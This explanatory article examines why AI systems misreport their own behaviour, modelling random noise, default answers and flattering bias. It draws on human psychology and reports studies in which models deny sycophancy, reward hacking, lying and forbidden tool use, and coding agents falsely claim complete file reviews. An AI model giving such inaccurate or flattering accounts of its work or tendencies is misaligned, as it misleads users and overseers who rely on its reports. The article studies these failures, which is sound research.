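# When AI systems misreport themselves: random error, default answers and flattering bias

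## What does the direction of a self-report error tell us?

A self-report is an AI system's statement about its own behaviour, traits, abilities, states or completed work. Such statements would be useful to developers because direct tests cover only a small share of the situations that arise once people use a system. But self-reports are often wrong, and the pattern of the errors is a clue to their cause. The errors may be random, repeat a stock answer, or lean towards whatever makes the system look good.

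Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed, but it did so in tests. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to suppose that it had answered a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then insisted that another option was right. They asked how many times out of 100 it would switch. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the model answered 0 for every subject. When Blandfort and Pawar ran these exchanges, it switched more often in some subjects than in others. Tests of smaller Llama models show how common this tendency, known as sycophancy, can be. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave way on 38.6% of the usable MMLU questions when the user pushed back without any argument.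 In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B dropped 43.1% of its correct answers. These rates may not apply to Llama-3.3-70B.

### How researchers measure the error

To tell whether a self-report is wrong, researchers need a true value, which is an independently measured quantity to check it against. For a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way), the true value is a rate, so they have to measure the behavior repeatedly. Blandfort and Pawar put 20 questions per subject through the two-turn exchange and calculated the share of initially correct answers that the model then gave up. This rate is imprecise. If a model gets 15 of the 20 right at first, a single changed answer moves its rate by almost seven percentage points. They therefore estimated how well a perfect predictor could do against rates this noisy, and dropped the cases where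 the noise was too large relative to the signal.

Whether a self-report is wrong also depends on the test it is compared with. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models, each time alongside a control that was identical except that it left out the user's pushback. The control is necessary because models sometimes change their answers without any pushback. In one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 26% of the time. The wording of the pushback mattered even more. On a set of moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 percentage points over the control, while a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by 4.0. If the model estimated this increase at 5 points, it would be about right for the mild challenge and about twenty points too low for the opinion.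 A self-report can therefore be called an error only if the question put to the model describes the same situation as the test.

Claims about completed work are easier to check because they can be compared with a record of a single run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files, then checked the tool logs, which list every command an agent issued and the text that came back. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in the output. An agent that skimmed every file would pass this lenient test, so if an agent claims a complete review and fails, the claim is false even if skimming counts as review.

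With a reported value and a true value in hand, researchers can score the mismatch in several ways. The signed error is the reported value minus the true value, so its sign shows the direction of the mistake. The absolute error is the same difference without its sign and shows only the size. Correlation ignores the level of the answers altogether and measures whether the system gives higher numbers where the true values are higher. Take an invented model whose true rates of giving in are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four subjects, and three sets of answers it might give:

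| Answers for the four subjects | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −25 points | 25 points | undefined |
| 20, 40, 10, 30 | 0 | 15 points | 0 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | −10 points | 10 points | +1 |

The scattered answers in the middle row have no direction, but they would mislead someone who wants to know where the model is weak. The answers in the bottom row put the subjects in exactly the right order, but every one is too low. A flat denial never varies, so its correlation is undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero. Real forecasts can also have large errors with little overall bias. One of Blandfort and Pawar's predictors, which used only the measured behaviour of other models, was off by 18 points on average, but its signed errors averaged −1 point.

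A flattering error makes the system look better than it is. The error is negative (the reported number is too low) for a harmful behaviour and positive (too high) for a creditable one, such as accuracy in an exam. For some behaviours, there is no agreement on which direction is flattering. When a customer-service agent hands a difficult caller to a human, this may be prudence or evasion, and Blandfort and Pawar leave such hand-offs out of their list of harmful behaviours.

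### Two explanations, two questions

An AI system may misreport itself because it has no way of knowing the correct answer. People can know some things about themselves in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which others can only infer from a person's face, words or physiology. The corresponding ability in an AI system is called introspective access, which means basing a self-report on information about itself that goes beyond general knowledge of AI systems.

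Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require only that a self-report be accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause it. Their example is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, running at a low temperature, inferred from the consistency of its recent replies that the setting was low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also require the process to be more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Temperature estimates fail that test because another model can read the same text and estimate just as well. The weaker standard is enough for explaining errors, because the explanation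 depends on whether specific information reaches the answer, even if an outsider could have had it too.

Researchers have not settled whether models have the stronger kind of access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses two findings. In one, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In the other, models' stated judgments about grammar tracked the probabilities those models assign to sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

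A system without access has to guess, and its guess comes from training. Its default answer is what it says about itself when it has nothing specific to go on. In the first stage of training, as *llms roleplay characters* explains, a system learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of internet writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to *On the functional self of LLMs*, a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people whose writing it learned from, and the model gets its beliefs about itself during post-training. Blandfort and Pawar argue that neither stage rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

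The other explanation is motivated misreporting, in which the system departs from what its own information supports because the departure serves a goal or because training rewarded it. A reward is a score for a model's output, and training adjusts the model to raise that score, even when the score favours the wrong thing. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work that traced sycophancy partly to human judges who preferred answers that agreed with the user. Judges who like an assistant that sounds dependable could similarly push models to describe themselves as dependable.

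Calling an answer "motivated" here means that it would have been different if the alternatives had sounded equally good or earned the same reward. It doesn't imply conscious intent. Smyth and colleagues also avoid inferring what the agent intended. Their criterion compares the agent's claim with its log.

These explanations answer separate questions. One is whether the system has the information, and the other is whether desirability moved the answer. A system with no specific knowledge of itself still has general knowledge of AI assistants, and the appeal of a better-sounding answer can pull it away from what that general knowledge supports. So there are four combinations:

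| | Desirability did not move the answer | Desirability moved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The system has the information | An accurate report, even of a failing | A report at odds with information within reach |
| The system lacks the information | A guess or default answer that may miss in either direction | A guess shaded towards the better-sounding answer |

The file reviews supply examples of both cases in which the system has the information, since the log of what an agent opened is part of the text it can draw on when it writes its final message. Claude Opus 5 left files unopened in 61 of its 100 runs. It accurately reported this unflattering fact in 25 of those runs and claimed a complete review in the other 36. These 36 fit the description of informed, flattering reports, but the presence of the information in the log doesn't prove that the model used it. On the role of desirability,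 Smyth and colleagues cite other research in which reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to favour apparent success over honesty.

Some of Gemini's errors in Comșa and Shanahan's conversations are plain mistakes by a system without the information. When simply asked to estimate its sampling temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually replied that it had none, and some of its replies confused the setting with body temperature. Neither error seems to flatter the model. Another example is harder to classify. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a short poem about elephants and added that it had read the poem aloud several times while revising, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to mimicry of the way human writers describe their work. They are probably right, but the false claim also makes the model sound diligent.

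Blandfort and Pawar's work on reward hacking better illustrates a guess biased by desirability. The model takes an exam that shows the points for each option, and the highest-scoring option is one the model believes is wrong. Given only a general description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated, on average, that it would take the points 75% of the time. When the researchers added an explanation of the measurement that described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points, the average estimate fell to 0%, although the model's behaviour in the exam had not changed. A similar addition slightly improved models' predictions of their own exam accuracy, where no answer amounts to admitting misconduct. Across all the models, self-reports on reward hacking had a correlation of only +0.02 with the measured rates, so there is little sign that the models were using specific knowledge of their own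 behaviour either. The added explanation may also have changed how Gemini interpreted the question, so desirability may not account for the entire fall from 75% to 0%.

Llama's 0% is harder to classify. The evidence is fairly clear that the model had little information about its own behaviour. Even when it saw the exact test questions, its forecasts had a correlation of only +0.20 with its own record, whereas the average record of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, reached +0.37. There is almost no evidence on whether the model answered 0% because that was the desirable answer. In the subject that Blandfort and Pawar use as an illustration, it also gave 0% when asked about "a capable AI assistant", so its answer about itself was no more favourable. And a rate cannot fall below zero, so an incorrect answer of 0% is always too low, whatever produced it.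 The direction of a single error therefore shows which way to correct the answer, but not why it was wrong.

### Why the cause matters

If a system lacks the information, asking it to be candid achieves little. Blandfort and Pawar tried a version of their question telling the model to answer as it would actually act, not as the questioner might like. They kept whichever version did better in preliminary tests, and the self-reports still had a correlation of just +0.04 with behaviour. Prompts that pressed models to admit to something above zero made the correlation worse. Better information helped somewhat. When models could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to +0.24. The alternative is to measure the behaviour from outside or, where that is impossible, to rely on measurements of a similar model.

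Motivated misreporting calls for different incentives. A coding agent that claims to have read unopened files already has the log, so giving it the log again would not help. Its developer would have to change what the training rewards, for instance by checking final messages against the logs and rewarding the agent for admitting gaps. Smyth and colleagues also tested whether making the work easier would help, by requiring agents to hand parts of the review to subagents. The agents covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still misled the user. If a system lacks the information and also biases its guess, new incentives alone would remove the bias but still leave the user with a guess.

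## What pattern of errors does each explanation predict?

Missing information and the pull of a better-sounding answer can both make a self-report wrong, and often in the same direction. A short equation shows what each contributes. Suppose that researchers have measured how often several language models behave in a certain way, and then ask each model for its own rate. The equation for the answer is:

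R = μ + λ(T − μ) + sδ + ε

- R is the report, the number the model gives.
- T is the true value.
- μ (mu) is the default answer.
- λ (lambda) is the degree of introspective access, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- δ (delta) is the size of the desirability shift, in percentage points.
- s is the direction of that shift: +1 for a creditable behaviour, −1 for a harmful one and 0 for a neutral one.
- ε (epsilon) is noise, which varies randomly from answer to answer and averages zero.

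The answer is the default plus a fraction λ of the gap between the default and the truth, plus a shift of δ points in whichever direction sounds better, plus some noise. With a default of 10%, a true rate of 50% and access (λ) of 0.5, the answer is 30% before any shift or noise. The equation describes only the answers, and a language model need not follow these steps to produce them.

The signed error is R − T. Subtracting T from both sides and collecting the terms gives:

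R − T = (1 − λ)(μ − T) + sδ + ε

Because the noise averages zero, the mean error at a given true value T is (1 − λ)(μ − T) + sδ. For a group of models that share λ, μ and δ, the group's average true value replaces T.

The error also depends on the true value. T appears only once on the right-hand side, multiplied by −(1 − λ), so each extra point of true value changes the error by λ − 1 points. This slope of the error on the truth is −1 with no access, because the answer stays the same while the true value changes, and 0 with full access. A desirability shift of the same size for every model changes all the errors by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the slope.

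### Missing access can look like flattery

Suppose three models show a harmful behaviour at true rates of 5%, 20% and 50%, an average of 25%. None has any access to its own behaviour (λ = 0), and desirability has no effect on their answers (δ = 0). All three learned from similar text that AI assistants do this about 10% of the time, so each reports 10%. Their errors are +5, −10 and −40 points, an average of −15. The first model overstates its rate, and the average error is negative only because 10% is below the average true rate. A negative average therefore doesn't show by itself that models favour flattering answers.

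Without a desirability shift, any bias comes from the default, and the mean error is (1 − λ) times the default minus the average true rate. If access is incomplete, the mean error is zero only when the default equals that average, which is 25% here. With no access and a default of 25%, the errors would be +20, +5 and −25 points, which cancel out even though every report is wrong. Partial access reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With a default of 10% and access of 0.5, the models would report 7.5%, 15% and 30%, and the mean error would be −7.5 points.

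There is no particular reason to expect a default to match the base rate, because the text a model learns from mostly describes older systems, and some of it describes how assistants ought to behave. The mismatch can make models look better or worse than they are. If models show a failing 2% of the time on average, the same 10% default makes them look worse by 8 points. A default of 70% for exam accuracy is too high for models that score 50% and too low for models that score 90%. Missing access therefore predicts that models will overreport rare failings and underreport common ones, if the default lies between the two rates.

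People make errors of this kind too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people cannot observe the mental processes behind their judgements, so they explain those judgements with common theories about what causes what. In one study they describe, 60 students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments. Some first learned what one randomly chosen participant had done. This information strongly affected the guesses about some experiments and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree every time, which is what the equation gives when λ is 0.

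In other studies, people missed real influences on their judgments and reported imaginary ones. When 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings, they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied it when asked. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib for some of them made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their tasks to have little bearing on self-esteem, so a wish to look good is unlikely to explain most of these errors. They conceded that the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

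The best evidence for shared theories comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read an application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the application estimated how much such facts would affect their own ratings. The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between .77 and .99. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where the correlation with the true effects was .94 for the readers' answers and .98 for the observers'. On the other three ratings, the readers' correlations with the true effects were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did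 about as badly. People's accuracy seemed to depend on whether the shared theory was correct.

The three-model example used the same default for everyone, so it left out a case that the intelligence rating illustrates. If the default varies from question to question, it can follow the truth without any access. Suppose it rises by β (beta) points on average for each extra point of true value. The slope of the report on the truth is then λ + (1 − λ)β. With no access and a β of 0.9, the reports rise by 0.9 points on average for each point of true value, and a researcher who assumed a fixed default would conclude that access was nearly complete. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test, which counts a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the prediction of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

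Some AI experiments have failed a test of this kind. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it read them. They then gave the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could detect its own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a simple classifier on the input alone, and it matched or beat the model. They also tried labels that came from the internal activity but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

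### How much access do people have?

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson have questioned their statistics and their choice of true value. Smith and Miller (1978) argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of the job-application experiment showed clear evidence of introspective access. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position was at best an indirect cause of the stocking choices. People usually looked at the pairs one at a time from left to right. If they preferred the current pair unless it seemed worse than the previous one, they would end up with the pair on the right and would be correct to say that they had chosen by quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to choosing the last of four apartments after viewing one a day from Monday to Thursday, and then being told that the day of the week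 had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the stocking study tests what people know about the causes of a mental process, whereas introspection is about the process itself.

On this view, the researchers compared the answers with the wrong T. Researchers can make the same mistake with a language model. If the model describes the rule it follows, but the researchers measured the effect of some incidental feature of the prompt, its description can differ from their measurement and still be correct.

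The claim that outsiders do just as well has also weakened. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies, each with nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 for movies. The 147 decision scientists who predicted the result for homes guessed .44 on average, and only three guessed .80 or higher.

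Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who had made the choices still did better, with average correlations higher by .17 for homes and .25 for movies, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. Observers who resembled them in age, race and similar respects did no better than other observers. This counts against at least one version of the idea that people might have known something about their own tastes without observing their decisions.

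So λ seems to be well above zero when people weigh attributes they know they are comparing, but it may be close to zero for influences nobody would think of, such as a word pair memorised a few minutes earlier. A single figure for human self-knowledge would hide this difference. The same applies to AI systems, because access to a record in the current conversation tells us little about access to a tendency that shows up only over thousands of conversations.

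Philosophers and psychologists call it confabulation when people answer without access. *Stranger than Fiction* adopts a definition in which a person cannot know the answer, gives one anyway instead of saying "I don't know", and does not intend to deceive. In the equation, this means that λ and δ are both 0.

### What a desirability shift adds

Now suppose the three models estimate their true rates of 5%, 20% and 50% correctly, but each subtracts 15 percentage points because the behaviour is harmful. The second and third models report 5% and 35%. The first would report −10%, but a rate cannot be negative, so it reports 0%. The table compares these answers with the earlier ones and adds a much larger shift of 50 points. The slope is for the straight line that best fits the three errors.

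| Case | Reports | Errors in points | Mean error | Slope of error on truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access, default of 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% | +5, −10, −40 | −15 | −1 |
| Access of 0.5, default of 10% | 7.5%, 15%, 30% | +2.5, −5, −20 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| Full access, 15-point shift | 0%, 5%, 35% | −5, −15, −15 | −11.7 | −0.19 |
| Full access, 50-point shift | 0%, 0%, 0% | −5, −20, −50 | −25 | −1 |

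Without the floor at 0%, the 15-point shift would produce a mean error of −15, the same as for the models with no access, but the pattern of errors would still be quite different. With no access, the errors go from positive to strongly negative as the true rate rises. With full access and a shift, every error would be −15 and the reports would keep the models in the right order. The floor weakens this contrast slightly by reducing the error of the 5% model, so the errors grow with the true rate and the slope becomes −0.19. Estimating λ directly from the slope would then give 0.81 instead of 1.

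With the 50-point shift, the contrast disappears because all three models answer "never" despite having access to the truth. Their reports do not vary, so they have no correlation with the truth, and the slope is −1, as it is with no access. A model with no access and a default of 0% would give the same answers. Both missing access and blanket denial by a system with access predict the very weak correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found between self-reports and behaviour.

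Asking about different behaviours should distinguish default answers from flattering bias more easily than a single set of denials would. A desirability shift lowers reports of harmful behaviour, raises reports of creditable behaviour and leaves reports of neutral behaviour unchanged. With a 15-point shift, a fully informed model would report a harmful behaviour with a true rate of 20% as 5%, a creditable one at 60% as 75% and a neutral one at 40% as 40%. Multiplying each error by s puts the harmful and creditable behaviours on one scale, where positive numbers are flattering. The average on this scale is δ + s(1 − λ)(μ − T). The second term can be positive or negative, depending on where the default lies.

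This all assumes that the shift has a fixed size. It might instead be larger for models with higher rates, since a model with a 50% rate has more to understate than one with a 5% rate. If fully informed models reported half of their true rates, the slope would be −0.5 and they would seem to have only half the access they actually have.

Psychologists call people's tendency to describe themselves too favourably "socially desirable responding". In *Two-Component Models of Socially Desirable Responding* (1984), Paulhus split it into impression management, in which people knowingly give others too favourable a picture, and self-deception, in which they believe that picture themselves. He found that existing questionnaires for desirable responding largely separated into these two groups. Whether people answered publicly or anonymously affected their impression-management scores more than their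 self-deception scores, as one would expect if only impression management depended on an audience.

Impression management fits the equation easily as a δ with a λ near 1. Self-deception is harder to place, because people who sincerely think too highly of themselves may have a favourable μ, even if they originally formed that opinion because it was pleasant. A language model could be in a similar position if post-training left it with an overly favourable description of AI assistants. Its answers would be sincere, in the limited sense that they matched the only information it had, but still flattering on average.

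The main objection to this line of research is that a favourable answer may be true. *Social Desirability Scales: More Substance Than Style* (McCrae and Costa, 1983) compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with their spouses' descriptions of them. Correcting the self-descriptions with scores from a desirability questionnaire did not improve the agreement between the two, and mostly made it worse. Apparently, some people who claimed to be unusually considerate really were considerate. An AI system that denies a failing may also be right, so its denial is no evidence of a desirability shift until someone has measured T.

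### How noise turns into bias

Noise averages zero in the equation, but a reported percentage has to stay between 0 and 100. Suppose a model has full access and no shift, and its noise adds or subtracts 10 points with equal chance. If its true rate is 50%, it reports 40% or 60%, and the average is correct. If its true rate is 4%, it reports 14% or, because it cannot go below zero, 0%. The average is then 7%, which is 3 points too high. At a true rate of 96%, it reports 86% or 100%, and the average is 3 points too low. Noise near either end of the scale therefore moves the average report toward the middle. This mostly makes good systems look worse than they are, because it exaggerates their rare failings and understates their high success rates.

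Small tests can also distort the measured rate that a self-report is compared with. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of not misbehaving in any of 20 trials. The researchers would then record 0% as the true rate, and an accurate report of 5% would look too high.

Claims about whether a job is finished are an extreme case, because they have only two values. An agent that has finished can only underclaim, and an agent that hasn't can only overclaim. Suppose that 80 out of 100 runs end unfinished, and that the agent misstates the outcome in a random 10% of runs. It will overclaim about eight times and underclaim about twice. The agent looks biased toward overclaiming if we only count errors, but its error rate is about 10% for both finished and unfinished runs.

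Even noise that never reaches the ends of the scale can look like bias if researchers group answers by stated confidence. For example, a model might answer equal numbers of questions on which it has a 60%, 70% or 80% chance of being right, with its stated confidence equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. Its average confidence is correct for each type of question. But all the answers given with 90% confidence come from the 80% questions, so the model looks overconfident when it is most sure. It also looks underconfident when it is least sure, because the answers given with 50% confidence all come from the 60% questions.

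Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this effect to explain a contradiction in research on human judgement. Psychologists studying how people revise their opinions had sorted answers by the true probability and found people too cautious, while those studying confidence had sorted answers by the probability people stated and found them overconfident. Erev and colleagues obtained both results from the same data by changing how they analysed it. They also reproduced both with a mathematical model in which random error is added to a person's true judgement before they answer.

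Researchers who check self-reports can make the same mistake. If they test only the cases where a model gave its lowest estimates of its own failings, the true rates will tend to be higher than the estimates even if the model has no bias, because random error will have lowered many of those estimates.

Harvey (1997) replied that people who explain overconfidence this way seem to mean something different by the word from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) also criticized the argument, in the journal that had originally published it. Such errors shouldn't be dismissed in practice, because a user who hears "90% sure" from a model that is right 80% of the time has been misled, whatever the cause. But the noise argument does mean that we can't infer a motive from that pattern.

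Noise is also easier to measure in a language model than in a person. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, whereas people remember their earlier answers. Averaging the answers removes the variation between runs. If a question's wording skews the answer every time, the average will be skewed too, so researchers also need to vary the wording.

### Regression and comparisons with others

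Low scorers on a test tend to overestimate how well they did compared with other people, while high scorers slightly underestimate it. Kruger and Dunning described this pattern in 1999 and attributed it to low scorers' lack of metacognitive skill, the ability to judge one's own performance. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, repeated the study and found no evidence that any of several candidate variables explained the pattern. They proposed a simpler explanation that combines people's general tendency to rate themselves as better than average with regression to the mean. Regression to the mean occurs when two measures are only loosely related, so people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other.

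The equation reproduces the pattern with only these two parts. Suppose the default is the 50th percentile, λ is 0.2 for everyone, and the better-than-average tendency adds 12 points. People in the bottom quarter, whose true position averages 12.5, place themselves at 54.5, which is 42 points too high. People in the top quarter, who average 87.5, place themselves at 69.5, which is 18 points too low. Low scorers make much larger errors although everyone has the same access. Without the added 12 points, the errors would be +30 and −30. With full access, both groups would be 12 points too high. Krueger and Mueller likewise found that the errors stopped being lopsided when they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect from their data. The calculation can't show whether the 12 points reflect vanity, because a default of 62 with a push of only 2.4 points, or a default of 65 with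 no push, would give the same errors.

Part of the regression can come from the test itself. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article on the British Psychological Society's website, calls the usual analysis "double dipping" because researchers use the same test score to sort people into high and low performers and to calculate the error in their self-estimates. Bad luck on the test can therefore both put someone in the low group and make them seem to have overestimated their performance.

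A sycophancy test could make a model with perfect self-knowledge appear to misreport itself. Suppose the model's true rate of giving in averages 20% across subjects, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points. With twenty questions per subject, random error would add nearly nine points of noise to each measured rate. The model's reports would then rise by only about 0.57 points for each point of measured rate, so the slope of the error would be about −0.43 instead of 0. In subjects where the measured rate was high by chance, the model would seem to understate how often it gives in. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to sort the subjects and the other half to calculate the errors.

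Kruger and Dunning replied to Krueger and Mueller in the same journal issue, arguing that the new study had used unreliable tests and unsuitable measures of metacognitive skill. They added that regression could not explain their own experiments. In one of these, a short training session in logic helped poor performers judge their results more accurately. The last objection is fair, because regression explains the shape of a graph but gives no reason for self-knowledge to improve after training. That improvement suggests that access can differ between people and can change, whereas the calculation above gave everyone the same λ.

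Default answers can also lead people to misjudge how they compare with others, even when they have no preference for a flattering answer. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, argued that people know more about their own performance than about other people's, so their estimates of others stay closer to the default. Suppose the default is 50, and people have access of 0.8 to their own scores and 0.4 to other people's. On an easy quiz where everybody scores 90, they estimate 82 for themselves and 66 for others, and conclude that they are better than average. On a hard quiz where everybody scores 10, they estimate 18 for themselves and 34 for others, and conclude that they are worse than average.

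In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) report that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks yet place themselves too low compared with others, and do the opposite on easy tasks. They found that a third kind of overconfidence, excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, was more persistent than overestimating one's score or one's standing relative to others. Psychologists who favour a motivational account can also point out that people rate themselves above average in honesty, for which there is no easy or hard test.

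The same calculation applies when researchers compare a model's answer about itself with its answer to a generic-subject question, which asks about AI systems in general. Suppose every system shows a failing 5% of the time, the default is 25%, and a model has access of 0.6 to its own rate and 0.2 to the general rate. It will report 13% for itself and 21% for AI systems in general. Both figures are too high, and they differ only because the model has better information about itself, but the gap makes it look as if the model rates itself above its peers. If every system showed the failing 60% of the time, the model would report 46% for itself and 32% for AI systems in general, and would seem to rate itself below them.

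## Do models describe their own tendencies too favourably?

Blandfort and Pawar asked models about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general", and compared both answers with the models' measured behaviour. On average, models understated their harmful behaviour, more so when asked about themselves. But a good part of the understatement remained when they were asked about AI agents in general. Models seem to share an overly favourable picture of AI systems, and to describe themselves even more favourably.

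### What the models had to predict

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations. Three draw on the MMLU exam questions. One of these counts correct answers, and the other two are the tests of sycophancy and reward hacking described earlier. In DiscrimEval, the model makes yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs, parole and similar matters. The test measures how much more or less often the model favours applicants of various ages, sexes and races than a 40-year-old white man. MASK tests whether the model will lie under pressure, by contradicting something it accepted when the question was neutral.

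The other four evaluations test AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools. In PropensityBench, an agent under growing pressure can use a forbidden tool that works as well as the safe one. Two come from τ²-bench, where the agent works for an airline and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. One measures how often the agent gives in and makes a forbidden change, and the other how often it transfers the customer to a human. The last, agentic misalignment, is a set of scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which something threatens the agent's goals. It measures how often the agent blackmails someone, leaks documents or lets a person die.

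Each evaluation had several conditions, such as the subjects of the exam, and the models predicted a rate for each. Six of the models were small or mid-sized, including Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each took part twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, making twelve entries in total. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. Some asked the model, some ran it on invented scenarios of the same kind, and some did not use it at all. They chose each method's settings on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the methods once on the rest.

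They calculated the noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from a perfect predictor, by simulating repeated measurements and taking the square root of the agreement between two of them. They dropped a model's result on an evaluation if the ceiling was below about 0.71 or if the behaviour never varied, which removed 15 of the 108 combinations of entry and evaluation. In nine of those 15, the model never showed the behaviour.

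A model can only show self-knowledge where its behaviour differs from that of other models. The share of measurable variation in a model's rates that the other models don't account for is 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, the share is 0.56 when r = 0.6 and c = 0.9. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly score low in the same subjects, and as high as 0.97 for violations of the airline's policy. Poor self-prediction is therefore much stronger evidence of missing self-knowledge in the airline test than in the exam.

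### Self-reports were barely accurate

The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates for eight of the methods.

| Basis for the prediction | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
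| Another model's prediction from those same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' average answer about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

More information made the answers more accurate, but asking the model about itself gave no advantage. When the exact questions were shown, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 was within the margin of error, so leaving the model out of the question did not measurably reduce accuracy. A model reading its own record also did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record as an outsider.

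The +0.35 for the other models' answers is slightly inflated because it comes from an average, and averaging removes noise. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a fairer test that compared each model's answers with the behaviour of every model. If the answers contained specific self-knowledge, they should match the model's own behaviour better than that of other models. The correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of the others. In the equation's terms, λ was close to zero, and the modest accuracy came mostly from a default that varied from question to question and partly followed the truth.

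On sycophancy, some models even had the order backwards. They consistently rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most.

### Which way the errors leaned

Across all the evaluations, direct self-reports were 19 percentage points too low on average. This average includes both harmful behaviours and exam accuracy, where a low answer is unflattering. The next table separates the two and shows how the error changed when the question was about AI agents in general. All figures are in percentage points, and some differences look slightly off because of rounding.

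| Evaluation | Which answer flatters | Error, asked about itself | Error, asked about AI agents in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Lower | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Reward hacking | Lower | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Airline policy violations | Lower | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| PropensityBench | Lower | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| MASK (lying) | Lower | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Agentic misalignment | Lower | −33 | −17 | −17 |
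| Exam accuracy | Higher | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| DiscrimEval | Neither | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Hand-offs to a human | Unclear | −38 | −11 | −27 |

The largest error was on PropensityBench, where every model said it would never use the forbidden tool under any condition. Since every answer was zero, an average error of −42 points means that the models used the tool about 42% of the time. This average leaves out three of the twelve entries (both versions of GPT-5.5, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning) because they never used the tool in any test condition, so their answers were correct. Including them would bring the average error to about −32 points. The same answer was right for some models and badly wrong for others, as we would expect if they all answered zero by default.

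The models also had errors in common. When Blandfort and Pawar replaced each model's self-report with the average of the other models' self-reports, the mean error was again −19 points.

### What changes when the question is about the model itself

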